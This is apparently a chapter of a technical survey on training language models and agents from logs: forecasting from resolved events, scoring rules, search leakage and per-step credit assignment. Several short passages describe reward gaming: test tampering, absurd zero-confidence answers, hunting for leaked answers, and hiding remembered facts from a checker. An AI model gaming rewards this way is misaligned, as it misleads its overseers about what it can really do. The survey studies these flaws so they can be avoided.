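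In other projects, the agent has to rebuild an entire program. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), an AI system writes a specification of an existing program, and the agent has to rebuild it without seeing the original code or the tests. The specification includes a list of the public functions the agent must provide, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. Before a task enters the training set, the original code must earn the full reward and an untouched workspace must earn zero. This check can't detect tests that fail a good alternative or pass a half-finished program.

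*ProgramGym* (2026) also has agents reproduce existing programs, but its tests check only the finished program's external behaviour, so the agent can organise the code however it likes.

Rewards have also become more detailed. In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent revises its fix after seeing the result of one selected test, but not the test's code. A fix that fails this test earns 0.1. One that passes it but fails the project's full set of tests earns 0.2, and one that passes everything earns 1.0. An agent that tampers with the tests earns nothing. The large gap between 0.2 and 1.0 gives the agent little reason to stop at passing the one test.

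Models that have already had a lot of reinforcement learning continue to improve with more. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) raised the coding model Kimi K2.7's score on the FrontierCode benchmark from 30.1% to 42.3%. Two months later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported an increase from 44.2% to 50.0% on the same benchmark for the larger Kimi K3.

Tests built around an existing program can still teach an agent to copy the program's mistakes. If the expected results come from running the program, and the program rounds a tax calculation the wrong way, an agent that rounds it correctly fails the test. Checking that the program passes won't reveal the error, because the expected results are its own output. Someone has to compare them with what the program was supposed to do, which the source code may not specify.

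## Resolved events: training forecasters on what happened

A forecast can be scored against what happened, so nobody has to write a test for it. For example, a log entry might contain the question "Will the central bank cut interest rates in March?", the news available in February, and the answer, yes. The agent's action is its forecast, and the bank would have made the same decision whatever the forecast was. That one answer is therefore enough to score every possible action, whether the forecast is 20%, 60% or any other number. Unlike the bail records, the log has no missing counterfactual outcomes, and learning from it doesn't require propensities.

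Reinforcement learning is useful for training forecasters because a language model usually writes out its reasoning before giving a forecast, and may also search for news. The log doesn't show which reasoning or searches would have led to the best forecast, so reinforcement learning lets the model try several and reinforces the ones that led to better scores. If the model produced only a number, reinforcement learning would be unnecessary, as it was for the bank messages with known labels.

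Past events are less useful for training forecasters if forecasts influenced them. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and so cause the failure. The record then doesn't show what would have happened after a less alarming forecast.

Resolved events also can't show what a decision would cause. If a shop cuts prices whenever it expects a bad month, its records will show low sales in discount months. A forecaster trained on those records would be right to predict low sales when told of a discount, but a manager who concluded that discounts reduce sales could be wrong. The pneumonia model made the same kind of error about asthma.

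### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Let p be the forecast and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a penalty:

(p − y)².

The logarithmic score is a reward, always zero or below:

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. The table shows average scores for events that happen 70% of the time. The last column uses a reward of 1 for picking the right side and 0 otherwise.

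| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) | Right-or-wrong reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.22 | −0.63 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.29 | −1.39 | 0.70 |

If the true probability is q, the average Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. The second term reflects randomness that nobody can predict, so even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 here. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on any set of questions.

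The right-or-wrong reward is the same for a 60% forecast as for a 99% one, so it doesn't correct exaggerated forecasts. If the model's confidence is its probability of answering "yes", this reward pushes it to 100%, as in the 70/30 log. Antunes and colleagues expect such training to cause overconfidence for this reason. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) place the right-or-wrong reward at the overconfident end of a range of rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and the biases in their experiments tended to follow that order.

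For some questions, the model must give an answer, such as the name of the next prime minister, and its confidence in that answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier term to the reward for a correct answer. If that term has too much weight, the model can do better by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, which gets a perfect Brier score. With a weight of 3, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 on average for giving it with 50% confidence, and 0 for the absurd answer. Tan and colleagues show that a weight of 1 or less removes the incentive to give absurd answers.

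### Two models trained on resolved questions

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated automatically from news articles. For each question, the model received only articles published before a cutoff date, and a separate AI model with access to later news determined the answer. During training, Qwen3-32B made four forecasts per question, with the log score as the reward. The training forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the test forecasts from February 2025 or later.

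One test set had 500 questions generated in the same way, and the other had 293 questions written by people on the forecasting site Metaculus. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated | Calibration error, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
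| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The untrained model barely beat a constant forecast of 50%, while the trained one beat a model seven times its size. The baselines don't include a simple correction that makes the untrained model's probabilities less extreme, so some of the gain may come from better-judged confidence rather than a better understanding of events.

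In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to find its own evidence. Their 2,113 training questions and 265 test questions came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They kept questions whose market price implied a probability between 10% and 90% at the cutoff, 7 to 90 days before the answer was known. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, could run up to three web searches, read pages and look up economic data, with filters to remove anything from after the cutoff. It never saw the market price. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the model gave no forecast.

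The trained model had an average Brier score of 0.254 on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.5, which was no longer the strongest Claude model, scored 0.256 with the same tools, three other commercial models scored between 0.273 and 0.286, and the market price scored 0.189. A gap of 0.002 over 265 questions is too small to rank the top two models, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating the frontier models they tested. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, better than all five models. Giving no forecasts would have scored the same, because the team counted each missing forecast as 0.25.

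Training improved the model. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it went from answering 79% of questions to nearly all of them. It also made 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8.

A third project, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), separates searching from judging. It trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, asking for forecasts on several dates before each event was settled. Many questions had more than two options, so the Brier score adds up the errors on all the options and can reach 2. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every option the same probability. Training on only one date per event gave a score of 0.668.

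When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Giving the same reader the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into more accurate probabilities. The trained model still had a worse log score than the market.

### How one outcome can mislead

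A sound forecast often scores worse than a reckless one. Levy (2025) gives the example of a die roll in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis. The right forecast for a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, a forecast of 100% scores best.

For the 70% events in the table above, a forecaster who says 90% likewise scores better than one who says 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. But the honest forecaster, who says 70%, scores better by a larger margin when it doesn't happen, and after 100 independent questions has the better total about 98% of the time. Distinguishing 70% from 75% with the same reliability takes about 1,500 questions. Questions about the same election or war are not independent, so a real log needs more. Ye and colleagues' forecasts on several dates gave the model more situations to learn from, but the 3,965 forecasts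 still depended on only 1,028 outcomes.

Levy measured the effect of this noise with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model learned from the true answers. For a second copy, Levy treated each answer as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so an answer of 40 became 100 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first copy gave the original answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third copy, rewarded only for using the right format, reached about 67.5%, so training on the noisy outcomes was slightly worse than training with no information about the answers. When Levy trained models on real resolved questions, they ended up giving 50% as their answer to every question.

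Levy had more success with market prices as the target. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to match the prices of 512 popular Polymarket questions more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The reward is a decision-matching one with traders as the decision-makers, so it doesn't reward the model for forecasting more accurately than the market.

Noise may not fully explain why Levy's models settled on 50%. Ye and colleagues show that GRPO distorts forecasts when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores. For example, if a group contains forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% for events that happen 70% of the time, only the 70% forecast has a positive average advantage under the Brier score without the division. With the division, the average advantages are −0.54, 0.11 and 0.43, so training favours 80%. This happens because the three scores are more than twice as spread out when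 the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the spread removes the extra penalty a confident miss should get.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the division improved the probabilities and did not significantly change how often the option rated most likely was right. Turtel and colleagues also left it out. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping it and says that this weakens the thesis's results on training from outcomes.

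### Later information in search results and summaries

Training on old questions works only if the model can't look up the answers, and search engines' date filters don't prevent it from doing so. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected roughly 100 pages for each of about 390 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

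Many pages change after publication. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article included a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Dates can also be wrong. One page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Even an omission can reveal the answer. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, a forecaster can infer that none started by 2024.

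El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on 93 questions for which a page gave away the answer. A model that read the pages with major leaks had a Brier score of 0.108. With clean pages it scored 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244). An agent that earns rewards this way could learn to look for leaks rather than to forecast.

Search results can still reveal later events after leaky pages are removed, because those events affect which old pages rank highly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results included articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas war only in 2023. Afifi and colleagues block betting sites, remove text with later dates and have another AI model check each result, but they still use live search,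 so this kind of leak could remain.

Summaries can also leak the answer. Levy gave the models AI-written news summaries, and according to the October note, 8 of the 1,024 contained the market price the model was supposed to predict, or a figure close to it. Levy calculates that this could have changed the gap between two models by at most 0.039, while the trained models led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.2 to 0.3.

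The note also responds to readers who saw a leak in another summary. Levy's software wrote it in October 2025, for a question about whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July. Levy replies that the forecast date was the day of the summary, so the traders had the same information. That answers the charge of leakage, but a question whose deadline has passed no longer tests forecasting. (The summary was also wrong, and led a trained model to answer 100% when the market price was below 1%.)

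### Later information in the model's memory

A language model may have memorized an event's outcome from its original training data. The three projects above avoided this by using only events that happened after their models' training data ended or after the models' release. Each new model therefore needs new questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on questions that are still open and gives the reward once the answers are known. This rules out leaked answers, but training has to wait until the events resolve.

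Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, try to make older events usable by training the model not to rely on what happened later. The model has to list its evidence with dates, and software counts the claims from after the cutoff. If any answer in a GRPO group contains such a claim, every answer in the group gets the reward

exp(−0.5n),

where n is its number of late claims. That is 1 for a clean answer, 0.61 for one late claim and 0.37 for two. Only when the whole group is clean does the reward depend mainly on the prediction's accuracy, so the model can't make up for a leak with a better prediction.

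The study tested two models on ranking stocks, predicting athletes' salaries and predicting court rulings. Training reduced the proportion of late claims from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Giving the untrained models date-filtered search results increased the proportion in four of the six model-task combinations.

But the reward checks only the evidence that the model lists, so a model could learn to use a remembered fact without listing it. The share rankings give some reason to suspect this. Random rankings would score 0.5 on average, and the untrained models scored 0.476 and 0.497 on recent periods that they couldn't remember. The trained models scored 0.625 and 0.630 on the first half of 2020, which they could remember. Zhang and Stadie see this as genuine prediction from earlier information, but using remembered facts would produce the same pattern, and so might a period that was easier to predict.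 Testing the trained models on the recent periods would help distinguish these explanations.

### From a forecast to a decision

A good forecast is useful only if someone acts on it correctly. For a choice between acting and waiting, let a be the cost of acting when it wasn't necessary and b the cost of failing to act when it was. Acting is better if the probability is at least

a / (a + b).

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a college deciding whether to support a student who may drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the college should offer support whenever the probability of dropout is above about 9%.

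They gave six small language models 200 cases of this kind, with various costs and wordings. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. Adding the costs also changed the stated probabilities, although the evidence was the same. Fine-tuning on worked examples reduced the contradictions to under 2% for three of the models, but only when the costs were presented in a familiar form. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that a problem's wording has little effect on the strongest models' decisions, so this may be mainly a weakness of smaller models.

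When a decision depends on several forecasts, the forecasts may also contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about related events in stock returns and calculated the guaranteed profit from betting against their answers. They found substantial contradictions, which irrelevant details in the question could increase tenfold.

Betting markets test forecasts and decisions together. If a favourite has an 85% chance of winning, a trader who pays 90 cents for a contract that pays a dollar on a win will be right 85% of the time but lose 5 cents per contract on average. A reward for accuracy ignores the price and so encourages such bets. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which rewarding accuracy made an agent more accurate but worsened its returns. It also cites a trial in which six leading models each traded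 with $10,000 for 57 days, and all lost between 16% and 31%.

Even a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can lose money. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Market price | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| True probability | 5% | 10% | 85% |

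The forecast has a better expected Brier score than the price, but a trader who bets only on the largest disagreement pays 10 cents for outcome 1 when it is worth 5. Gu and colleagues prove that betting on every outcome in proportion to the difference between forecast and price is profitable in expectation whenever the forecaster beats the market on the Brier score, as long as the bets hardly move the price. In this example, most of the profit would come from betting against outcome 2.

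This rule doesn't make up for poor forecasts. Wang and colleagues replayed 58 archived trades under different rules, using the same forecasts. Equal stakes lost 10.7%, and stakes in proportion to the disagreement with the market lost 55.5%. A rule that dropped doubtful trades and limited the stakes gained 15.9%, though on a very small sample. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always forecasting 50%, so the largest disagreements with the market were often the largest mistakes.

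Most decisions, unlike a small bet, are meant to change the event. The college needs to know how likely the student is to drop out with support and without it. The 9% threshold assumes that support would prevent the loss. If advisers supported the students they were most worried about, their worry would be a confounder. A forecaster trained on the college's records could then be perfectly calibrated and still fail to estimate the effect of support reliably.

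## Logged runs of language-model agents: which step earned the result

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn it writes a message or uses a tool, such as a search or a database query, then reads the reply and decides what to do next. A forecaster gets a score for a single answer, but an agent that handles complaints or repairs failed servers may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it succeeded. Its log contains every turn but usually only one result, at the end.

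*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers, published between January 2024 and July 2026, on assigning credit within agent runs and long chains of reasoning. Of the 56 that propose a new method, 35 deal at least partly with agents, including 4 on teams of agents. Runs can be long, averaging about 64 turns per task in one software-repair experiment that the survey cites.

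### One result for every step

The simplest method rewards every step with the final result of its run. GRPO, the algorithm from the code case, does this after subtracting the group's average from the result. Suppose a support agent resolves 60% of its tickets. Before any rescaling, each step on a resolved ticket gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and each step on an unresolved ticket gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. If the agent searched the help pages twice for the same thing and then solved the problem, the second search also gets 0.4. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents that look up evidence, which can reach the right answer after redundant searches.

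Over many tickets these errors tend to cancel. If the second search makes no difference, the agent still resolves 60% of the tickets on which it searches twice, and the search's average reward is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. But the log may contain only 50 such tickets. The search's total reward over those 50 has a standard deviation of about 3.5, while a useful step that raises the success rate on 50 tickets from 60% to 65% has an expected total of 2.5. A useless step's total exceeds 2.5 by chance about 24% of the time. If the log contains 30 kinds of useless step, training will therefore reinforce about seven of them more strongly than it reinforces the useful step on average.

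Training only on resolved tickets removes even this partial correction, because no failures remain to offset the successes. The agent then learns to search twice as often as in the successful runs.

Training on whole-run results also penalizes good steps in failed runs. If an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and does everything else correctly, all of its later steps get the same penalty as the mistake. Zhang's survey also cites an experiment in which agents trained on whole-run results drifted into repetitive behaviour. The survey attributes this to a training signal too noisy to separate productive steps from redundant ones.

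### Runs that succeeded by luck

An action that is worse on average can still produce the best results in the log. Suppose an operations agent can deal with a fault by following a repair procedure, which always earns 5, or by restarting the server, which earns 10 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Restarting earns 3 on average. If the log contains 100 uses of each action, about 30 runs earned 10, all of them restarts. An agent trained only on those runs learns to restart every time, so it averages 3, while the logged runs averaged 4. Collecting more data doesn't help, since a larger log has the same proportions.

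The losing runs contain the missing information. If training keeps them and sets each run's reward to its result minus the average result, which is 4, then restarting has an average reward of 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1, and the repair procedure has an average reward of 1.

A popular way of training on logs has the same weakness as selecting the best runs. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to predict each recorded action from the recent history and the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the run. The user enters a target return, and the model picks an action that tended to precede such a return in the log. After each step, software subtracts that step's reward from the target.

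The Decision Transformer is trained by supervised learning on a fixed log, without Bellman updates, so it avoids the overestimates those updates can produce. On nine logs of simulated walking, running and hopping robots, it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for cloning, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Cloning only the best runs often worked about as well, but Chen and colleagues had to test the results in the simulator to find the right share of runs to keep.

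In the server example, a Decision Transformer with a target of 10 restarts the server and earns 3 on average. With a target of 5, it follows the procedure, because restarting never earns exactly 5. A modest target isn't always safe, though. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a log with three actions, each taken a third of the time. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. Of the runs that paid 1, a third used this second action, so a policy with a target of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages

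⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The server example does not meet this condition, because restarts work 30% of the time overall but worked in every run that earned 10. The problem is hard to see in the standard robot and Atari tasks because they are nearly deterministic, so a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. Customers are less predictable, and a reply that satisfied one may annoy the next.

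Their remedy, called ESPER, also works on a fixed log. It groups runs so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict the environment's responses. It then replaces each run's return with its group's average and trains on these averages. In the server example, the restarts could form one group, with an average return of 3, and the repairs another, with an average of 5. Asking for the highest available return then produces the repair procedure. The table shows each method's best average result on three tasks that involve chance, where the maximum is 1.

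| Task | Return-conditioned policy | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning solves the gambling example because its value estimates average over wins and losses.

### HarnessMDP: weighting whole runs

In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller on logged agent runs using only the overall result of each run. At each step, the controller only selects which of seven kinds of operation an unchanged language model will perform, including retrieving information, calling a tool, checking a result and submitting the answer.

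For each run i, they compare its final score G with the average score of all logged runs on the same task, which prevents easy tasks from dominating. The difference, A, sets the weight of the whole run:

w = exp(A / β).

Training is then behaviour cloning in which every step of a run has this same weight. The constant β determines how strongly training favours the better runs. Yi and Song prove that this reweighting makes a behaviour more common if it occurs more often in highly weighted runs, whether or not it caused their high scores.

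The exponential also makes the method sensitive to luck. In the server example, A is 6 for a lucky restart, −4 for an unlucky one and 1 for a repair. With β = 2, the average weight is 6.1 for restarts and 1.6 for repairs, so the controller would restart the server 79% of the time. It would choose repair more often than restart only if β were above about 5.9. Logging several runs per task doesn't solve this, because the method weights each run separately instead of first averaging A over the runs that took the same action.

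The experiments covered six sets of tasks, each with 80 training and 20 test tasks, and adapted versions of two public benchmarks, with 16 training and 20 test tasks. The scores are the team's own and range from 0% to 100%. The table shows changes from the original agent's scores in percentage points. One comparison cloned the log, and another forced the agent to check its work before every submission.

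| Tasks | Original agent | HarnessMDP | Cloning | Forced check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail customer service | 33.7% | +18.2 | +8.2 | +0.1 |
| Database questions | 41.5% | +13.2 | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| Coding | 71.2% | +10.0 | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| Planning | 38.5% | +2.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| Knowledge work | 45.0% | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Research questions | 31.4% | −0.3 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| Long memory | 45.3% | −0.3 | −5.8 | 0.0 |
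| Several tools | 52.8% | −1.3 | −6.8 | +0.3 |

Weighting beat plain cloning on all eight sets, so the controller did learn something from the final scores. The gains were large on only three sets, and each figure comes from 20 test tasks, repeated nine times. The coding gain is harder to interpret than the other two because the team replaced the original score, on which the agent was already close to the maximum, with one that also counts testing and checking.

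The controller learned to check its work more often, which Yi and Song emphasise, but this can't fully explain the 18.2-point retail gain. It ran a check in only 17.2% of retail runs, so even if each of those runs had gone from 0% to 100%, the average would have risen by 17.2 points. On research questions, the controller also began submitting too early, in 25% of runs compared with none before. A single score for the whole run can't show which of these changes helped.

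### Learning a value for each step

A model that predicts the final result partway through a run can divide the credit more finely. Let V(x) be the expected final result from situation x. The StarCraft agents used the change in V after an action as that action's credit. Generalised advantage estimation, a common extension, also counts later changes, with weights that shrink over time:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

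where δ_t = r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t).

Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel, and the predicted chance of resolving the ticket starts at 40%. It stays there after the agent searches the help pages, rises to 70% when the agent looks up the tracking record, stays at 70% after a second search and reaches 100% with a refund. With λ = 0 and γ = 1, the two searches get no credit, and the lookup and the refund get 0.3 each, but any error in V goes directly into the credit. With λ = 1, a step's credit is the actual result minus the prediction before the step, which relies less on V but includes all the luck that followed. Raising λ from 0 to 1 gradually reduces the effect of errors in V and increases the effect of later luck.

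Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks back from the result instead. In one version, the credit for action a in a run that ended with result z is

(1 − π(a | x) / h(a | x, z)) · z.

Here π is the probability that the policy takes the action in situation x, and h is the probability that it took the action, given that the run ended with z. If the agent searches twice on half of all tickets and on half of the resolved ones, the two probabilities are equal and the second search gets no credit. A useful step that occurs on half of all tickets but two-thirds of the resolved ones gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.667 = 0.25 each time the agent succeeds. The formula assumes that every possible result could have followed the action, so it suits tasks that end in success or failure better than it suits the server example, where a restart can never lead to a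 result of 5.

A team can estimate V or h from a fixed log. According to the survey, these estimates measure what a step caused only if, at every step, the log records all confounders and covers the alternative actions.

Zhang proves that without them, a log may not even show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose half of all tickets come with an attachment that the log doesn't store. The agent passes exactly those tickets to a specialist and answers the rest itself, and every ticket is resolved. The log would be the same in two different cases. In the first, the specialist could have resolved every ticket, but the agent would have failed on those with attachments, so passing a ticket on raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points on average. In the second, the agent could have resolved every ticket, but the specialist would have failed on those without attachments, so passing a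 ticket on lowers the chance by 50 points on average. Only 10 of the 42 methods that the survey examines closely address missing information of this kind.

### IBM's step rewards from ranked runs

In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, IBM researchers Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) used a fixed log to learn rewards for individual steps. The log has 819 runs, with 12,079 turns in total, by agents looking for the cause of a computer system's failure. The agents were built on six language models, and the runs cover 12 kinds of incident from a public benchmark.

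Each turn was first reduced to a few variables. The situation records which parts of the system the agent currently considers the main fault, consequences of that fault, or normal, and the action is the part it examines next. A model can learn much more from 819 runs in this form than from their raw text, but the learned policy can't use any information the summary leaves out.

A language model then scored each run by comparing the agent's diagnosis with the known cause. The team used the scores only to rank runs, and trained a small network to give every step a reward. If S is the sum of a run's step rewards, training maximises

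log[exp(S_better) / (exp(S_better) + exp(S_worse))]

over pairs of runs. Suppose the better run examined the database and then the network, and the worse one examined the database and then the login service. If the database step was the same in both, its reward cancels, and the comparison affects only the other two. Many such comparisons can separate steps that a shared result would treat alike. But if two steps always occur together, the rankings can't show which one deserves the reward, and a useless step that good runs happen to contain will still look valuable.

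The team used conservative Q-learning to train a policy from these rewards. The policy guides the language model but doesn't replace it. The software can add the policy's suggestions to the prompt, drop steps that the policy rates poorly or change the order of the investigation. The team tested the resulting system on six further incidents, with 15 attempts at each. They counted an incident as solved if at least one of three attempts found the cause.

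All the versions did better than the original agent, and the improvement was statistically significant with the two more detailed summaries of the situation. Policies trained on the learned step rewards ranked best. Those trained by conservative Q-learning on the final result alone ranked lower and were often statistically indistinguishable from cloning and the unassisted agent. One version that dropped poorly rated steps also cut the text the model had to read per diagnosis from 439,000 to 305,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

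This is direct evidence that dividing up the credit can help, although six incidents are a small test. The result also depended on knowing the true cause of every training incident. The benchmark's designers knew the causes because they had created the faults themselves, but a company would need its engineers to establish the cause of each past failure.

### Asking a language model after the run

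Someone who reads a finished run can often see where it went wrong, and a language model can do the same. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) turns such judgments into numbers. After a run, one language model reads what happened from a given step onwards and writes advice for that step. The method adds this advice to the agent's prompt and measures how the agent's probabilities change. Up to a term that is the same for every action in that situation, the credit for action a is

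β log[π′(a | x) / π(a | x)],

where π is the agent's probability without the advice and π′ the probability with it. Suppose the advice on the missing-parcel ticket is "you already have the tracking record". If the probability of a second search falls from 40% to 10%, the logarithm is −1.39. If the probability of a refund rises from 20% to 50%, it is 0.92.

A theorem in the paper shows that for any such change in probabilities, there is some reward for which these numbers are the correct credits. The calculation is therefore consistent even if the advice is wrong. Experiments are needed to check whether the implied reward matches the real one.

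One experiment used a row of cells with a key at the left end and a door at the right, where the researchers could calculate every action's true value. The method needed about a hundredth as many runs as the standard approach, which averages the results of repeated attempts. On four tasks in a simple grid world, agents trained with the method needed far fewer runs to reach about the same final performance as agents trained with standard reinforcement learning.

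A language model's advice may be less reliable when it depends on a particular company's rules, such as refunding late parcels only after a depot has confirmed the loss. The model is less likely to have learned such rules than common facts, such as that keys open doors. The judging can be done on a fixed log, since it needs only the recorded run and access to the agent's probabilities. The full training method collects new runs in every round, so it needs a live environment or a simulator.

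### Rerunning from a step with a different action

The most direct way to measure a step's contribution is to go back to it and try something else. The team restores the situation just before the step, runs the recorded action and an alternative through to the end several times each, and calculates

credit = average result with the recorded action − average result with the alternative.

Averaging over reruns reduces the effect of luck. Ten reruns of the server restart would usually include several failures, even if the logged restart worked. The survey proves that this estimate is correct on average if both sets of reruns start from the same state and continue under the same conditions. The estimate still depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Issuing a refund may look valuable compared with ignoring the customer but worthless compared with sending a replacement.

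A log alone is seldom enough to test an alternative step. Giving the model the old text again doesn't restore the database or the customer's mood to what it was at the time. The operations agent needs a copy of the system in which to repeat the fault, and the support agent needs a simulated customer. The exception is a team of language models that communicate only through recorded text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that if the log contains everything a later agent reads, researchers can run the alternative instead of predicting its result.

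Reruns can also turn failures into training data. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for small changes that would have repaired a failed run and reuses the repairs as examples. The food-delivery company's team similarly found and corrected the first wrong decision in each failed conversation.

### Checking credit signals against reruns

Reruns take a lot of computation, so most training relies on signals that need less. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Heady Zhang, 2026) tested whether those signals identify the steps that affected the result. The test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which software can restore any earlier state exactly. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024.

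The first version of the paper, from August 2026, covers 2,034 steps from 50 runs. At each step, Zhang reran the recorded action at least three times. Zhang also drew four other actions that the agent might have taken and ran each to the end at least three times. This took more than 20,000 reruns. Zhang left out the 13.1% of steps where the agent so rarely chose anything else that up to 300 draws didn't produce four alternatives. At 30.5% of the remaining 1,768 steps, the recorded action and the alternatives led to different average results.

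That percentage is only a rough guide to how many steps matter, because it includes differences due to chance and misses effects that a few reruns can't detect. An action that works 60% of the time still fails three times in a row about 6% of the time. At 1,184 steps, or 67%, every rerun failed whatever the agent did. A stronger agent would probably reach fewer such situations, so more of its choices might affect the result.

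Zhang compared two common signals with the measured effects. One is a version of hindsight credit that uses the probability the agent gives the recorded action after being told the outcome. The other is a score from a larger language model acting as a judge. The table gives rank correlations within runs, with 95% intervals in brackets. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the steps. For comparison, the third column gives the interval after randomly shuffling each run's scores among its steps.

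| Signal | Correlation with measured effect | Shuffled scores | Correct direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindsight probability | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08) | 0.01 to 0.11 | 50.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.17) | −0.05 to 0.12 | 60.4% |

A rule fixed in advance counted a signal as failing if its interval overlapped the interval for its own shuffled scores. Both signals failed, and the hindsight signal failed again with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The rule is a strict test for the judge, which had a positive correlation and was right about a step's direction more than half the time. But the judge's highest scores fell on influential steps no more often than chance would predict.

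The hindsight signal mostly measured how likely the agent already was to take an action. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the agent's ordinary probabilities, and including the outcome in the agent's input added almost nothing. The original formula for hindsight credit compares the hindsight probability h with the ordinary probability π, which corrects for actions the agent would have taken anyway. The variant that Zhang later used for training instead compares each step's score with the average for the same run, so a routine action can score highly regardless of what it contributed.

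Zhang also trained agents in seven ways to compare rules for assigning credit. None of the trained agents reliably beat the untrained one. The apparent differences between them came from the amount of training, because rules that gave credit to fewer steps left fewer examples to learn from. Comparing two credit rules can therefore mislead unless both use the same number of examples.

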